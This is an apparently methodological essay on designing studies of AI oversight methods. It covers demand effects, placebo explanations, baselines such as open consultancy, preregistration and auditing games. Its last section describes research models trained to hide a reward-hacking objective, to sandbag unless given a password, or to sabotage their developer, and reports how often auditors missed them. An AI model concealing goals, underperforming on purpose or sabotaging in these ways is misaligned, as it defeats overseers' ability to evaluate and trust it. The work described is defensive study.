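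A later experiment in Orne's laboratory tested the effect of cues alone. Psychologists had reported that people behaved strangely after hours without normal sights and sounds. Orne and Karl Scheibe kept participants for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, so they were not deprived of anything. One group had a red panic button, while the ten controls had no button and knew they were controls. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the predicted direction, although only six reached a lenient 10% significance level. The experiment was small, but it is a good reason not to tell overseers that they are in "the control group without explanations".

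### Preferring the interviewer's technology

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much people favour technology they believe the interviewer made. They interviewed 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute, all of them men in Bangalore. Each man watched a short music video on two identical smartphones and said which looked better, if either. Reading from a script, the interviewer called the software on one of the phones "my new player".

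In the first experiment, the two videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Those who preferred the interviewer's video outnumbered those who preferred the other by 2.5 to 1 overall. This ratio ranged from 1.7 to 1 when a local researcher interviewed students to 5 to 1 when a foreign researcher interviewed drivers through a translator.

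In the second experiment, one video had a much lower resolution and half the frame rate of the other. The interviewer either said that the player showing the worse video was hers or claimed neither player. Each row of the table covers 50 men.

| Participants | Who claimed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
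| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |

The students most resemble typical participants in studies of AI tools, and their technical training did not protect them from the bias. The bias was smaller when the videos differed clearly, which suggests that it is strongest when the material is ambiguous. Much of what overseers look at is ambiguous, such as a heat map that partly covers the background.

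Many participants gave detailed reasons. One student praised a video for its better frame rate, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues think that participants really did see the interviewer's video as better, though a polite person could also invent a reason. Either way, a thoughtful comment in favour of a tool is weak evidence that the tool is good.

The experiment had only one foreign and one local interviewer, so it cannot separate the effect of being foreign from that of the translator or of the two women's personalities. The words "my new player" also combine two cues, that the player is the interviewer's and that it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested novelty alone in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. Their 48 participants compared pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair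 worked identically and differed only in an "old" or "new" label and in details such as colour or font. In the pair with the largest effect, 77% preferred the version labelled "new". Some of the preference in Bangalore may therefore have been due to novelty rather than to the interviewer.

Automating an experiment does not remove such cues. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) argue that researchers pay too little attention to demand characteristics in computerised studies because they think these studies are immune to some experimenter effects. They warn that these cues can lead researchers to infer effects that do not exist, and offer guidelines for reducing the problem.

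### Little effect in online surveys

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five published experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 participants and found that demand characteristics had almost no effect. In one experiment, participants chose between news items from different outlets, some of which were friendly to the participant's political party. In another, participants read about a planned white supremacist rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and said whether they would allow it.

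The researchers told a random part of the sample what they expected to find. They then compared the treatment effect among informed and uninformed participants:

$$D=(\bar y_{T,I}-\bar y_{C,I})-(\bar y_{T,U}-\bar y_{C,U})$$

Here $\bar y$ is an average response, $T$ and $C$ stand for treatment and control, and $I$ and $U$ for informed and uninformed. If informed participants help to confirm the hypothesis, $D$ moves in the predicted direction. $D$ generally stayed close to zero. In one survey, the researchers told some informed participants the opposite hypothesis, which also made no detectable difference. In other surveys, they offered some people an extra 25 cents for answering as the hypothesis predicted. The money had an effect in some experiments but no detectable effect on average.

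One explanation is that many participants did not take in what the researchers told them. When the researchers did not announce their hypothesis, 33% of participants picked the right one from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, explicitly announcing it raised this by only 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in the news experiment. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a similar suggestion by a researcher named Sood.

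Inattention would reduce any measured effect. Suppose learning the hypothesis shifts a participant's answer by 0.4 standard deviations, but only 14% of participants learn it from the announcement. Then $D$ is $0.14\times0.4$, or about 0.06. The first survey had 1,395 participants in six groups for the rally experiment, which gives $D$ a margin of error of roughly 0.26. Pooling all the experiments makes the estimate several times more precise, but an effect of 0.06 would still be hard to detect. Some participants may have understood the announcement and then forgotten it, in which case inattention reduced the effect by less.

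Other differences from the Bangalore interviews probably matter too, though no single experiment separates the possible explanations. The online participants never met the researchers, who stated a hypothesis but did not say that they had made anything. Most participants also saw only one version of the material, so even those who wanted to help had to work out what the other group was seeing and how their own answers should differ. In the news experiment, participants did see both options and could easily have chosen the one the researchers expected. They didn't, perhaps because people have firmer views about news outlets than about which of two identical videos looks better.

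Economists have also found evidence that typical demand effects are modest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately gave participants in 11 standard tasks cues about what the researchers wanted. Their estimated bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

Which evidence is more relevant depends on the oversight study. A study in which the builder of a tool sits next to participants and asks which of two tools they prefer is quite similar to the Bangalore interviews. An online study that shows each person one condition and counts the errors they find is more like the surveys, so a large effect seems less likely.

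### Expectations about AI

Participants may expect a tool to help simply because they think it uses AI, whatever they think the researchers want. Ma and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosch and others in which a system gave users no functional support. Telling users that it contained sophisticated adaptive AI still changed their expectations and how they rated it, which is a placebo effect. In an experiment by Denisova and Cairns, basic instructions led players to believe that a game had adaptive AI when it had none.

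Participants who expect a tool to help, or who want to please its makers, can simply rate it as more useful. Wanting to find more errors may make them try harder, but that can improve their performance only within the limits of their ability and the information they have.

The results of Ma and colleagues fit this reasoning. The "new" label shifted preferences strongly and raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Its effects on performance were modest and uneven. Participants missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard, while speed changed less. Expectations can therefore also have some effect on measured performance. Percentage changes in ratings and errors are not directly comparable, so the clearest evidence is the contrast between the strong shift in preferences and the modest changes in performance. Participants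 rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one, but that mainly shows that their ratings agreed with their preferences.

Counting detected errors is safer only if the study also counts false alarms. Participants who expect a tool to expose faults may report them on weaker evidence. Suppose participants without the tool report a fault in 50% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones, and participants with a useless tool do so in 65% and 45%. The detection rate is 15 points higher with the tool, but the difference between the reporting rates for faulty and sound models is still 20 points.

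Researchers should treat ratings of trust and usefulness as evidence about how people feel about a tool. Those feelings matter because people may not use a tool they dislike, but the ratings cannot replace a count of correct and incorrect judgements.

### Comparing real, uninformative and missing explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real explanation but is uninformative. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used one in an experiment with 1,150 online participants. The experiment tested six heat-map methods and measured participants' accuracy in forward simulation rather than their ratings of the maps.

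Each participant worked with one set of images and one kind of explanation. In each of three rounds, the participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Heat maps appeared only during the study phase, because a map shown in the test could give away the answer. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually prominent regions, computed without using the model. About 30 people took part in each condition.

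The first task used a model that classified huskies and wolves by their background. The second involved leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third involved two fox species that the model often confused. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for the two control groups and two of the six methods.

| Task | No explanation | Uninformative map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
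|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

The benefit of a real explanation can be split into two parts:

$$\text{real}-\text{none}=(\text{placebo}-\text{none})+(\text{real}-\text{placebo})$$

For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this gives $20.9=-3.0+23.9$ percentage points. The total, 20.9, is what a user gains by getting the explanation instead of nothing. The $-3.0$ is the effect of having any heat map, which can increase interest and effort but can also distract. The 23.9 is the effect of what the real map reveals about the model, if both maps raise the same expectations.

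In this experiment, the gains did not come from merely having a map to look at. The results are only weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that an uninformative explanation is worse than none. Accuracy was lower with the uninformative map in two tasks and slightly higher in the third. All three differences were smaller than the roughly five points that could easily be due to chance with 30 people per group and 21 predictions each. Together, the three results make it unlikely that the uninformative map raised accuracy by more than two or three points on average.

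The uninformative map could also have misled people. In a photograph of a husky on snow, the region that stands out is often the dog, but the model was using the background. A map that marks the dog could therefore make the real explanation look better by comparison, and the 23.9 points may overstate the value of the information in Grad-CAM's maps. The comparison with no explanation does not have this problem, and it still shows a large benefit.

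Colin and colleagues tested each method for significance against a no-explanation control, not against the placebo. Three methods passed this test for huskies and wolves, three for leaves and none for foxes. The choice of control hardly matters for large gains, but it could matter for Integrated Gradients on leaves. That method was about 8 points better than no explanation (p = 0.03) and less than 7 points better than the placebo.

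### Safeguards and their limits

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence from economics and conclude that good design is normally sufficient. Several precautions cost little. Someone other than the builder should run the sessions, and the tool should have a neutral name such as "display B", with no mention of which display is new or who made it. The team can name itself on the consent form and truthfully say that the study compares ways of presenting information. Participants may still guess which display is the invention, especially if the other is a plain list.

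A script or an automated procedure can still bias every participant in the same way. Dell and colleagues' interviewers read from a script that contained the cue. Before the study starts, someone who does not know which condition the team favours should read all the instructions and try to guess which one it is.

Some studies need a false cover story. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper, and told some of them that a technical error had frozen an animated chart. The real purpose was to test whether these reviewers would revise their scores enough after seeing the working chart, and knowing this could have changed their revisions. Studies of oversight seldom need such elaborate deception, because participants can know that they are looking for errors without knowing which tool the researchers hope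 will perform best. Deception also harms later research. One of Orne's participants remarked that "Psychologists always lie!", and people who believe this will look for a hidden purpose even when there is none.

A placebo explanation has to be convincing. If the map looks broken, participants will dismiss it, and the groups' expectations will no longer match. The team can check this by asking participants, after the instructions and one example but before the task, how much they expect the display to help. With 100 people per group, the difference in average expectations has a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, so the check can detect only fairly large differences. The question may also make people think about the tool's usefulness, so every group should answer it.

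After the task, researchers should ask participants what they think the study was about. Orne warns of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants do not want to spoil their contribution by admitting they guessed the purpose, and experimenters do not want to lose the data. He recommends starting with an open question, encouraging people to guess, and using an interviewer who has not seen how they performed. Researchers should not automatically exclude everyone who guesses correctly. If a tool works, the people it helped most may infer the hypothesis from their own success, and excluding them would make the tool look worse than it is.

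Orne also proposed a test to run before the main study. Researchers describe the procedure and show the materials to people from the same population, without having them do the task. They then ask these people what the study is trying to prove and how they would have answered. If twenty such people predict higher usefulness ratings for the new tool, demand characteristics alone could produce higher ratings in the real study, though this would not prove that they did. The test takes a few hours of participants' time, and these people cannot take part in the main study.

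The most informative safeguard is also the most expensive. Following the approach of de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, the team adds groups that receive deliberately strong cues. It tells some participants in each condition that it expects people like them to score high, and others that it expects them to score low. If $\bar y^{+}$ and $\bar y^{-}$ are the averages after these two cues, the true benefit $\tau$ of the tool lies within these bounds, apart from sampling error:

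$$\bar y_T^{-}-\bar y_C^{+}\;\le\;\tau\;\le\;\bar y_T^{+}-\bar y_C^{-}$$

Suppose that without deliberate cues people rate the tool 4.0 and the control display 3.5 on a five-point scale, and that cues can shift each rating up or down by 0.4. The difference between the ratings could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.3, so the tool's higher rating could be entirely due to demand characteristics. Suppose the same people find 50% of errors with the tool and 40% without it, and that cues can shift each figure by only two percentage points. The improvement is then between 6 and 14 points, so demand characteristics of this size can't explain all of it.

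The bounds are valid only if the cues push people in the intended direction and are at least as strong as the study's accidental cues. A blunt cue can backfire if participants lean the other way to be honest, and inattentive participants will not respond to any cue, so the team should ask afterwards what people remember of the cue. A sentence on a screen may influence people less than a hopeful inventor in the room, so the method is better suited to online studies. Four groups of 100 people would give each bound a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is twice the average effect that de Quidt and his colleagues found. The *Online Appendix* to their paper provides a package for the calculations in the statistics program Stata. A team that cannot afford four extra groups could give the two cues only to people who use the tool, which would at least show how easily their answers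 shift.

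## Choosing the comparison conditions and fixing the analysis in advance

A method can do well in a study because the comparison condition is weak, or because the team chose part of the analysis after seeing the results. Either can happen even when the overseers have no preference and the scorers are masked. The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues is a useful example because they reported their choices in enough detail for readers to calculate how much some of those choices mattered.

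### Dropping the best unaided participants

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI and split them into two groups of five. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and sociology. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too short to read a story in full. Each person first answered 100 questions with a chat assistant, then a different 100 without it.

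| Condition | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, as reported | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, with the dropped participant restored | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| Assistant alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant, as reported | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The reported figures for people cover four of the five participants in each group, because the researchers excluded the one who did best without the assistant. The excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions in one group and 89% on the story questions in the other. Including the excluded exam participant raises the unaided average on the exam questions from 57.2% to $(4\times57.2+84)/5=62.6\%$.

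The researchers removed these two participants because sandwiching requires people who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply, and both had outscored the model's best result. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading. They acknowledge that the removal created "a real but unavoidable selection effect" and made it harder to observe cases where the assistant does not help.

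The paper does not give the two people's scores with the assistant, so nobody can calculate the average gain for all ten participants. If the assistant made no difference to these two, the gain falls from 18.2 points to 14.6 on the exam questions and from 28.2 to 22.6 on the story questions. The participant dropped from the exam questions would have had to score about 11% with the assistant for the gain on those questions to disappear. Excluding these two people therefore cannot explain the whole benefit.

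Dropping the two people does change whom the result is about. Each of them scored higher without help than the other four members of the group did when they had the assistant and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote (78% and 86%). The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that finding a talented overseer can help as much as supplying an assistant.

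The selection effect was also avoidable. Dropping the best of five people from the same normally distributed population lowers the group's average by about 0.29 standard deviations. In a study with separate groups, a useless tool would appear to have a benefit of that size if the team dropped the best person from the control group only. The bias is smaller when the same person leaves both conditions, as here, because some of that person's ability would have raised the assisted average too. A team can prevent the problem by giving candidates a separate screening test and setting the highest acceptable score beforehand. If one candidate in five scores too high, the team needs to screen 12 or 13 people to find ten.

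### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

The trial had no condition that showed what participants could achieve without examining the assistant's answers critically. A simple calculation shows how well they could have done on the exam questions with the strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspect, answering what they knew and deferring on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-choice questions and guesses the others. Her unaided accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$, so an accuracy of 57.2% implies that $k$ is about 0.43. If she defers whenever she does not know, and the assistant is right on 57.2% of those questions, her accuracy becomes

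$$0.43+0.57\times0.572\approx0.756$$

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match to the calculated score is partly luck, since the assistant was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard, and people sometimes misjudge whether they know an answer. Still, the strategy could account for most of the gain. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72.0%, but participants scored 76.8%, so something else probably helped. Participants reported asking the assistant for quotations and checking them against the story.

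In the 399 exam answers that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger in a second data set from the original researchers (3.6 and 5.8). Recchia and colleagues found no such relation for the story questions. The pattern does not prove that people were deferring, because anyone would send more messages about a hard question and also get it wrong more often.

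Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own on specialist questions. In the first, each participant answered four two-option questions, and half of the participants read arguments for both answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of the four. Always deferring to the model would therefore have scored 75%. Participants started at 55%. Those who read no arguments ended at 69%, significantly worse than deference, while those who read arguments ended at 73%, which was not reliably different from deference. In an exploratory finding, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

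The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. On average, the web searches made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

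Ten more people searched the web without seeing the model's answer, and they also averaged 73%. This group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Two of its members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. If Recchia and colleagues had excluded these two for their unusually high scores, the group's average would have fallen to about 69%, and seeing the model's answer would have looked helpful.

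### Consultancy, open consultancy and deference

Studies of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which an adviser argues for an assigned answer. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. In plain deference, the judge accepts the adviser's own answer without examining it. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the right answer, $b$ the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the wrong one, and $q$ the share of questions on which an adviser free to choose picks the right answer.

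| Comparison condition | Expected accuracy | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The judge's own accuracy | The method adds something |
| Consultancy | $(a+b)/2$ | It is better than an adviser who is wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy | $qa+(1-q)b$ | It is better than questioning a model that gives its own answer |
| Plain deference | $q$ | It is better than trusting the model |

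*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that consultancy is a weak baseline, because debate beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that consultancy was probably easy to beat for this reason.

The choice of comparison condition matters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant. Over 448 sessions of each kind, final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptics, which was not significant.

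Their results, split by the consultant's position, allow a comparison of debate with open consultancy and plain deference. Pooled over all sessions, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser picked the right side for 70% of claims, accuracy under open consultancy would be $0.7\times84+0.3\times37\approx70\%$, the same as under debate and plain deference. If the adviser were right for 90% of claims, open consultancy would give about 79% and deference 90%, and debate would come last.

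This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that judges respond to an adviser the same way whether or not it chose its side. It also doesn't show that deference is a good way to supervise AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who always believes a truthful model would beat most oversight methods on accuracy without overseeing the model at all. Consultancy is the more relevant comparison if the concern is a model that argues for falsehoods, because it shows how often such a model persuades the judge.

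They propose measuring how much a method rewards an AI system for telling the truth:

$$\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ are the probabilities that the judge gives to the system's answer when the system argues for the truth and for a falsehood, respectively. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who always defers gives both answers a probability of 1 and scores zero.

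They tested the idea on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge and a similar score that avoids infinite values. Debate scored about 1.4, the unaided judge 1.24 and consultancy about 0.3. Debate beat consultancy by about 1.1 but the unaided judge by less than 0.2. The experiment was small and involved no people, but it shows how much the size of a result can depend on what a method is compared with.

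Open consultancy is also closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares the judge in consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and in practice the model usually chooses that answer itself. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with model judges, an adviser that chose its own side was equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected its wrong choices much more often and its right choices only slightly more often.

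Debate can still outperform open consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared open consultancy with a form of debate in which a critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer. With language models as judges, debate did better for three of the five model pairs tested and made no detectable difference for the other two. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it still assigned the consultant its side.

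If a new study has room for only one comparison condition with an adviser, it should therefore use open consultancy. Plain deference takes almost no work to add, because the team only has to record the model's own answers. The team should also report accuracy separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. A method that raises accuracy from 20% to 40% on the questions the model gets wrong may be valuable even if it does not raise overall accuracy.

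### Giving the rival the same effort

A team that invents a method usually spends months improving it and much less time on the method it is compared with. A little work on the comparison method can shrink the measured advantage. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people using an AI assistant scored about 18 points higher than the assistant alone with a plain prompt, on both sets of questions. The researchers also tested the model alone after having it write out its reasoning 20 times and using an automatic scorer to select the best attempt. For the exam questions, they put five solved examples in the prompt. These changes reduced the advantage to about 10 points.

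Tuning the favoured method has a similar effect. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage for one pair of models was 14.0 points with the main set of prompts and 7.3 points with a simpler set. A team should set the same limit on tuning for both conditions, such as 20 hours of work or ten versions of the prompt, and keep a log. Someone who believes in the rival method could tune it, since the inventor of the favoured method has little reason to persist.

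Overseers in each condition also need equal practice. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, participants completed an average of 8.8 debate sessions but only 6.6 consultancy sessions. With 448 sessions of each kind, these averages suggest that about 51 people judged debates and 68 judged consultancies. The comparison may therefore reflect differences in practice and in who took part, although there is no evidence that it does. If a new tool needs half an hour of training, the control group should spend half an hour practising the same task with its own interface.

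The two interfaces should differ only in what the study is testing. Bowman and colleagues kept the same screen for the unaided condition and disconnected the chat window from the model. Time per question is harder to equalise because most tools take time to use. If people spend twelve minutes on a question with the tool and six without it, the team should add a condition in which unaided people must also work for twelve minutes. Otherwise, any gain with the tool could come from the extra time to think.

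A simplified version of the method is another useful comparison condition. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges did just as well, so a single critique supplied most of the benefit with fewer resources. If they had compared debate only with consultancy, they would have credited the benefit to the whole debate.

The order of the conditions can favour either one. Bowman and colleagues always ran the assisted condition first and argue that any learning would therefore have helped the unaided condition. That is true, but participants had already worked through 100 questions by then, and any tiredness or boredom would have hurt their unaided performance. Randomly assigning half of the participants to start without the assistant would have balanced both effects across the conditions.

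The conditions should run at the same time. In the human debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, they did not, because consultancy was added months after the experiment began. Recchia and colleagues changed the pay and instructions halfway through their second experiment, but each wave included people with and without the list of points to check, so both groups worked under the same terms. If each group had worked in a different wave, the new bonus of $15 per right answer could have produced a difference between them by itself.

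### Decisions made after seeing the results

Researchers have undisclosed flexibility when they can choose between several reasonable analyses and readers cannot tell which ones they tried. Suppose a team tests a useless method and measures both accuracy and confidence, which correlate at 0.5. If the team reports whichever measure gives a significant result, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 9%. If it measures only accuracy but tests for significance after each fifth of the planned sample, stopping as soon as it finds a significant result, the chance is about 14%. Combining such choices raises the risk further, and each can seem sensible at the time.

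In *Humans in the Loop*, a paper on economics, Stevenson and Fischman (2026) argue that standard errors understate uncertainty because they omit the variation from researchers' subjective choices.

The two groups in the experiment by Carro and colleagues started at different levels of accuracy, so the comparison depends heavily on the outcome measure. The published percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With these numbers, a simple test of the difference in final accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.24, far from significant. The difference in improvement is twice as large and would probably come much closer to significance. The researchers' main result, a significant improvement within the debate group, does not by itself show that debate was better than consultancy. Improvement is a reasonable measure, but a reader should be able to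 see that the team chose it before knowing which group had started lower.

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues could also have been reported in more than one way. Their main test of accuracy, which combined both waves of the experiment, found no significant difference between people with and without the list of points to check (p = 0.19). In the first wave alone, people with the list did significantly worse (p = 0.027), and in the second they did slightly better. A team that opposed such lists could have reported the first wave as its main result and described the second as a failed attempt to improve the procedure. The researchers had named the combined test as their main one in advance, so readers know how much weight to give the others.

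### What to fix before the study starts

Preregistration means publishing a dated statement of the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis before anyone sees the data. Recchia and colleagues did this for both experiments, specifying who would take part, how they would calculate each score and which test would decide each hypothesis. The table applies this to a comparison of an oversight method with open consultancy, using the 32 judges with 20 sessions each from the earlier sample size calculation. The numbers are only examples.

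| Decision | What a team could otherwise do late | A rule it could fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Drop people who did surprisingly well or badly | Admit only people who score below 60% on 30 screening questions, and keep everyone who starts |
| Rivals | Report only the rival that the method beat | Make open consultancy the main rival, and also report no help and plain deference |
| Versions | Improve the method's prompt halfway through | Freeze the prompts, interfaces and models for both conditions before the first session |
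| Main outcome | Switch between final accuracy, improvement and confidence | Use the share of correct final verdicts, and count a 50% probability as half right |
| Sample size | Stop when the result becomes significant | Run 32 judges for 20 sessions each, and analyse the results once |
| Exclusions | Remove sessions after seeing how they affect the result | Remove only sessions with a recorded technical failure, and also report the result with them included |
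| Statistical test | Try several models and report the best | Name one two-sided test and a simpler one to use if it fails |
| Interpretation | Call any favourable difference a success | State the smallest useful benefit and the result that would count against the method |

An exclusion rule fixed in advance can still be unfair. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues excluded and replaced people who averaged less than two minutes per question, which is a sensible check for carelessness. But if one condition takes longer by design, such a rule will remove more people from the quicker one, and some of them may just have been fast. The team should therefore report how many people it excluded from each condition.

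The plan should name one main analysis, because even planned analyses can give different results. In the second experiment, the main test of how much participants' probabilities for the right answer improved gave p = 0.09. A more complex model, planned as a secondary analysis, gave p = 0.010 for the same question. Both analyses suggested that people with the list improved slightly less.

Plans also go wrong for innocent reasons. In the first experiment, some of the planned statistical models failed to run properly, and one specification contained a logical error. Too few people from the intended pool took part, so the researchers opened the study to others. In the second, they changed the pay between waves and added the unaided group. They listed these deviations in an appendix, so readers can judge whether any of them favoured a particular result. A team can catch some of these problems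 by running the whole analysis on invented data before registering the plan. This takes a day or two, which is little compared with the work of running 640 sessions.

Preregistration does not make a weak comparison condition stronger. A team can preregister a comparison with a badly prompted model and follow the plan exactly. Referees should therefore check the quality of the planned comparison as well as the date of the plan, and ideally comment on the plan before data collection begins.

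### Exploratory work

Some researchers will object that nobody can preregister exploratory work. A team inventing an oversight method does not yet know which version will work, how overseers will use it or what to measure. A detailed plan at that stage would be mostly guesswork, and following it could stop the team from noticing something more interesting.

This is right about the discovery stage. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question partly to encourage participants to try different strategies, and the participants' notes were among the most useful results. Participants found strategies that no plan could have listed beforehand, such as exposing inconsistencies by resetting the conversation and asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question.

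But a discovery should be tested before anyone relies on it. Recchia and colleagues gave participants in their first experiment a tutorial on these strategies, and the participants still did worse than plain deference would have. The model and questions were different, so the strategies may still have helped in the original trial, but they were not enough to make a person a good overseer on harder questions.

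A team can therefore explore freely with one set of overseers and questions, then preregister a single comparison and run it with new ones. If it tests 20 useless variations at the 5% significance level, it should expect about one to look significant. When it tests that variation again on new data, the chance of another false positive is 5%. The second stage costs money, and a team that cannot afford it can still publish the exploratory results, provided it labels them as exploratory and lists every variation it tried.

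## Dividing the work between teams and repeating the study elsewhere

A team can preregister its analysis and mask its scorers on its own, but if it plants a fault in a model, it needs a second team to look for the fault without knowing what it is. It also needs another team to repeat the study to find out whether the result depends on who ran it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team gives a model a hidden flaw, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing the flaw. Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, is also the first author of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which proposed using such games to test auditing methods. The researchers trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in ways its developers did not intend) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model detected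 the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This is good evidence that masked people can find a hidden objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often they would. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

Later games added models with no hidden problem, so that auditors could also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic took part. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The other three did not hide their abilities but had odd habits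 meant to arouse suspicion.

A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. The team was not told this score before its second attempt, when it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It then classified two correctly. Coin flips would average 2.5 correct answers but would get two or fewer right half the time, so the second score does not show that the blue team was worse than chance.

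A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's predictions and evidence. To win, the blue team had to give every underperforming model a probability of at least 90% and every sound model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. A referee who knows the answers may find correct accusations clearer, so it would be safer for the referee to rate the evidence before seeing the answers.

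After the game, both teams tried further methods on the same models, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those methods, because everyone knew the answers by then. In many debugging studies, all the evidence comes from tests run by people who already knew the answers.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a game played within Anthropic. The company had cited its audits as evidence that its new models were unlikely to sabotage its work. To test the audits, researchers trained three models to sabotage the company and prepared two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results and classified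 all five models correctly. A random guesser would do this once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs. The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three.

Bowman is also an author, but masking made this much less of a problem than it was in the SHIFT experiment. He may have wanted the audit to succeed, but he did not know which models were saboteurs. The choice of faults is a bigger limitation because his colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, as the researchers clearly state.

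| Role | Sandbagging game | Saboteur game |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser of faults | Red team | Colleagues of the auditor |
| Tool builder | Blue team, mostly before it received the models | The company whose audits were under test |
| Overseer | Blue team, masked | One author, masked, with an automated agent |
| Scorer | Referee | Little to interpret, since the auditor gave each model a probability |
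| Later analysis | Both teams together | The auditor and his colleagues |

Auditing games separate the overseer from the person who chose the fault, but they usually leave the analysis, write-up and decision to publish within one group. Marks co-authored the papers on all three games and *AuditBench*. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a game organised by people with no connection to this group would add more evidence than another from within it.

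### Shared collections of models

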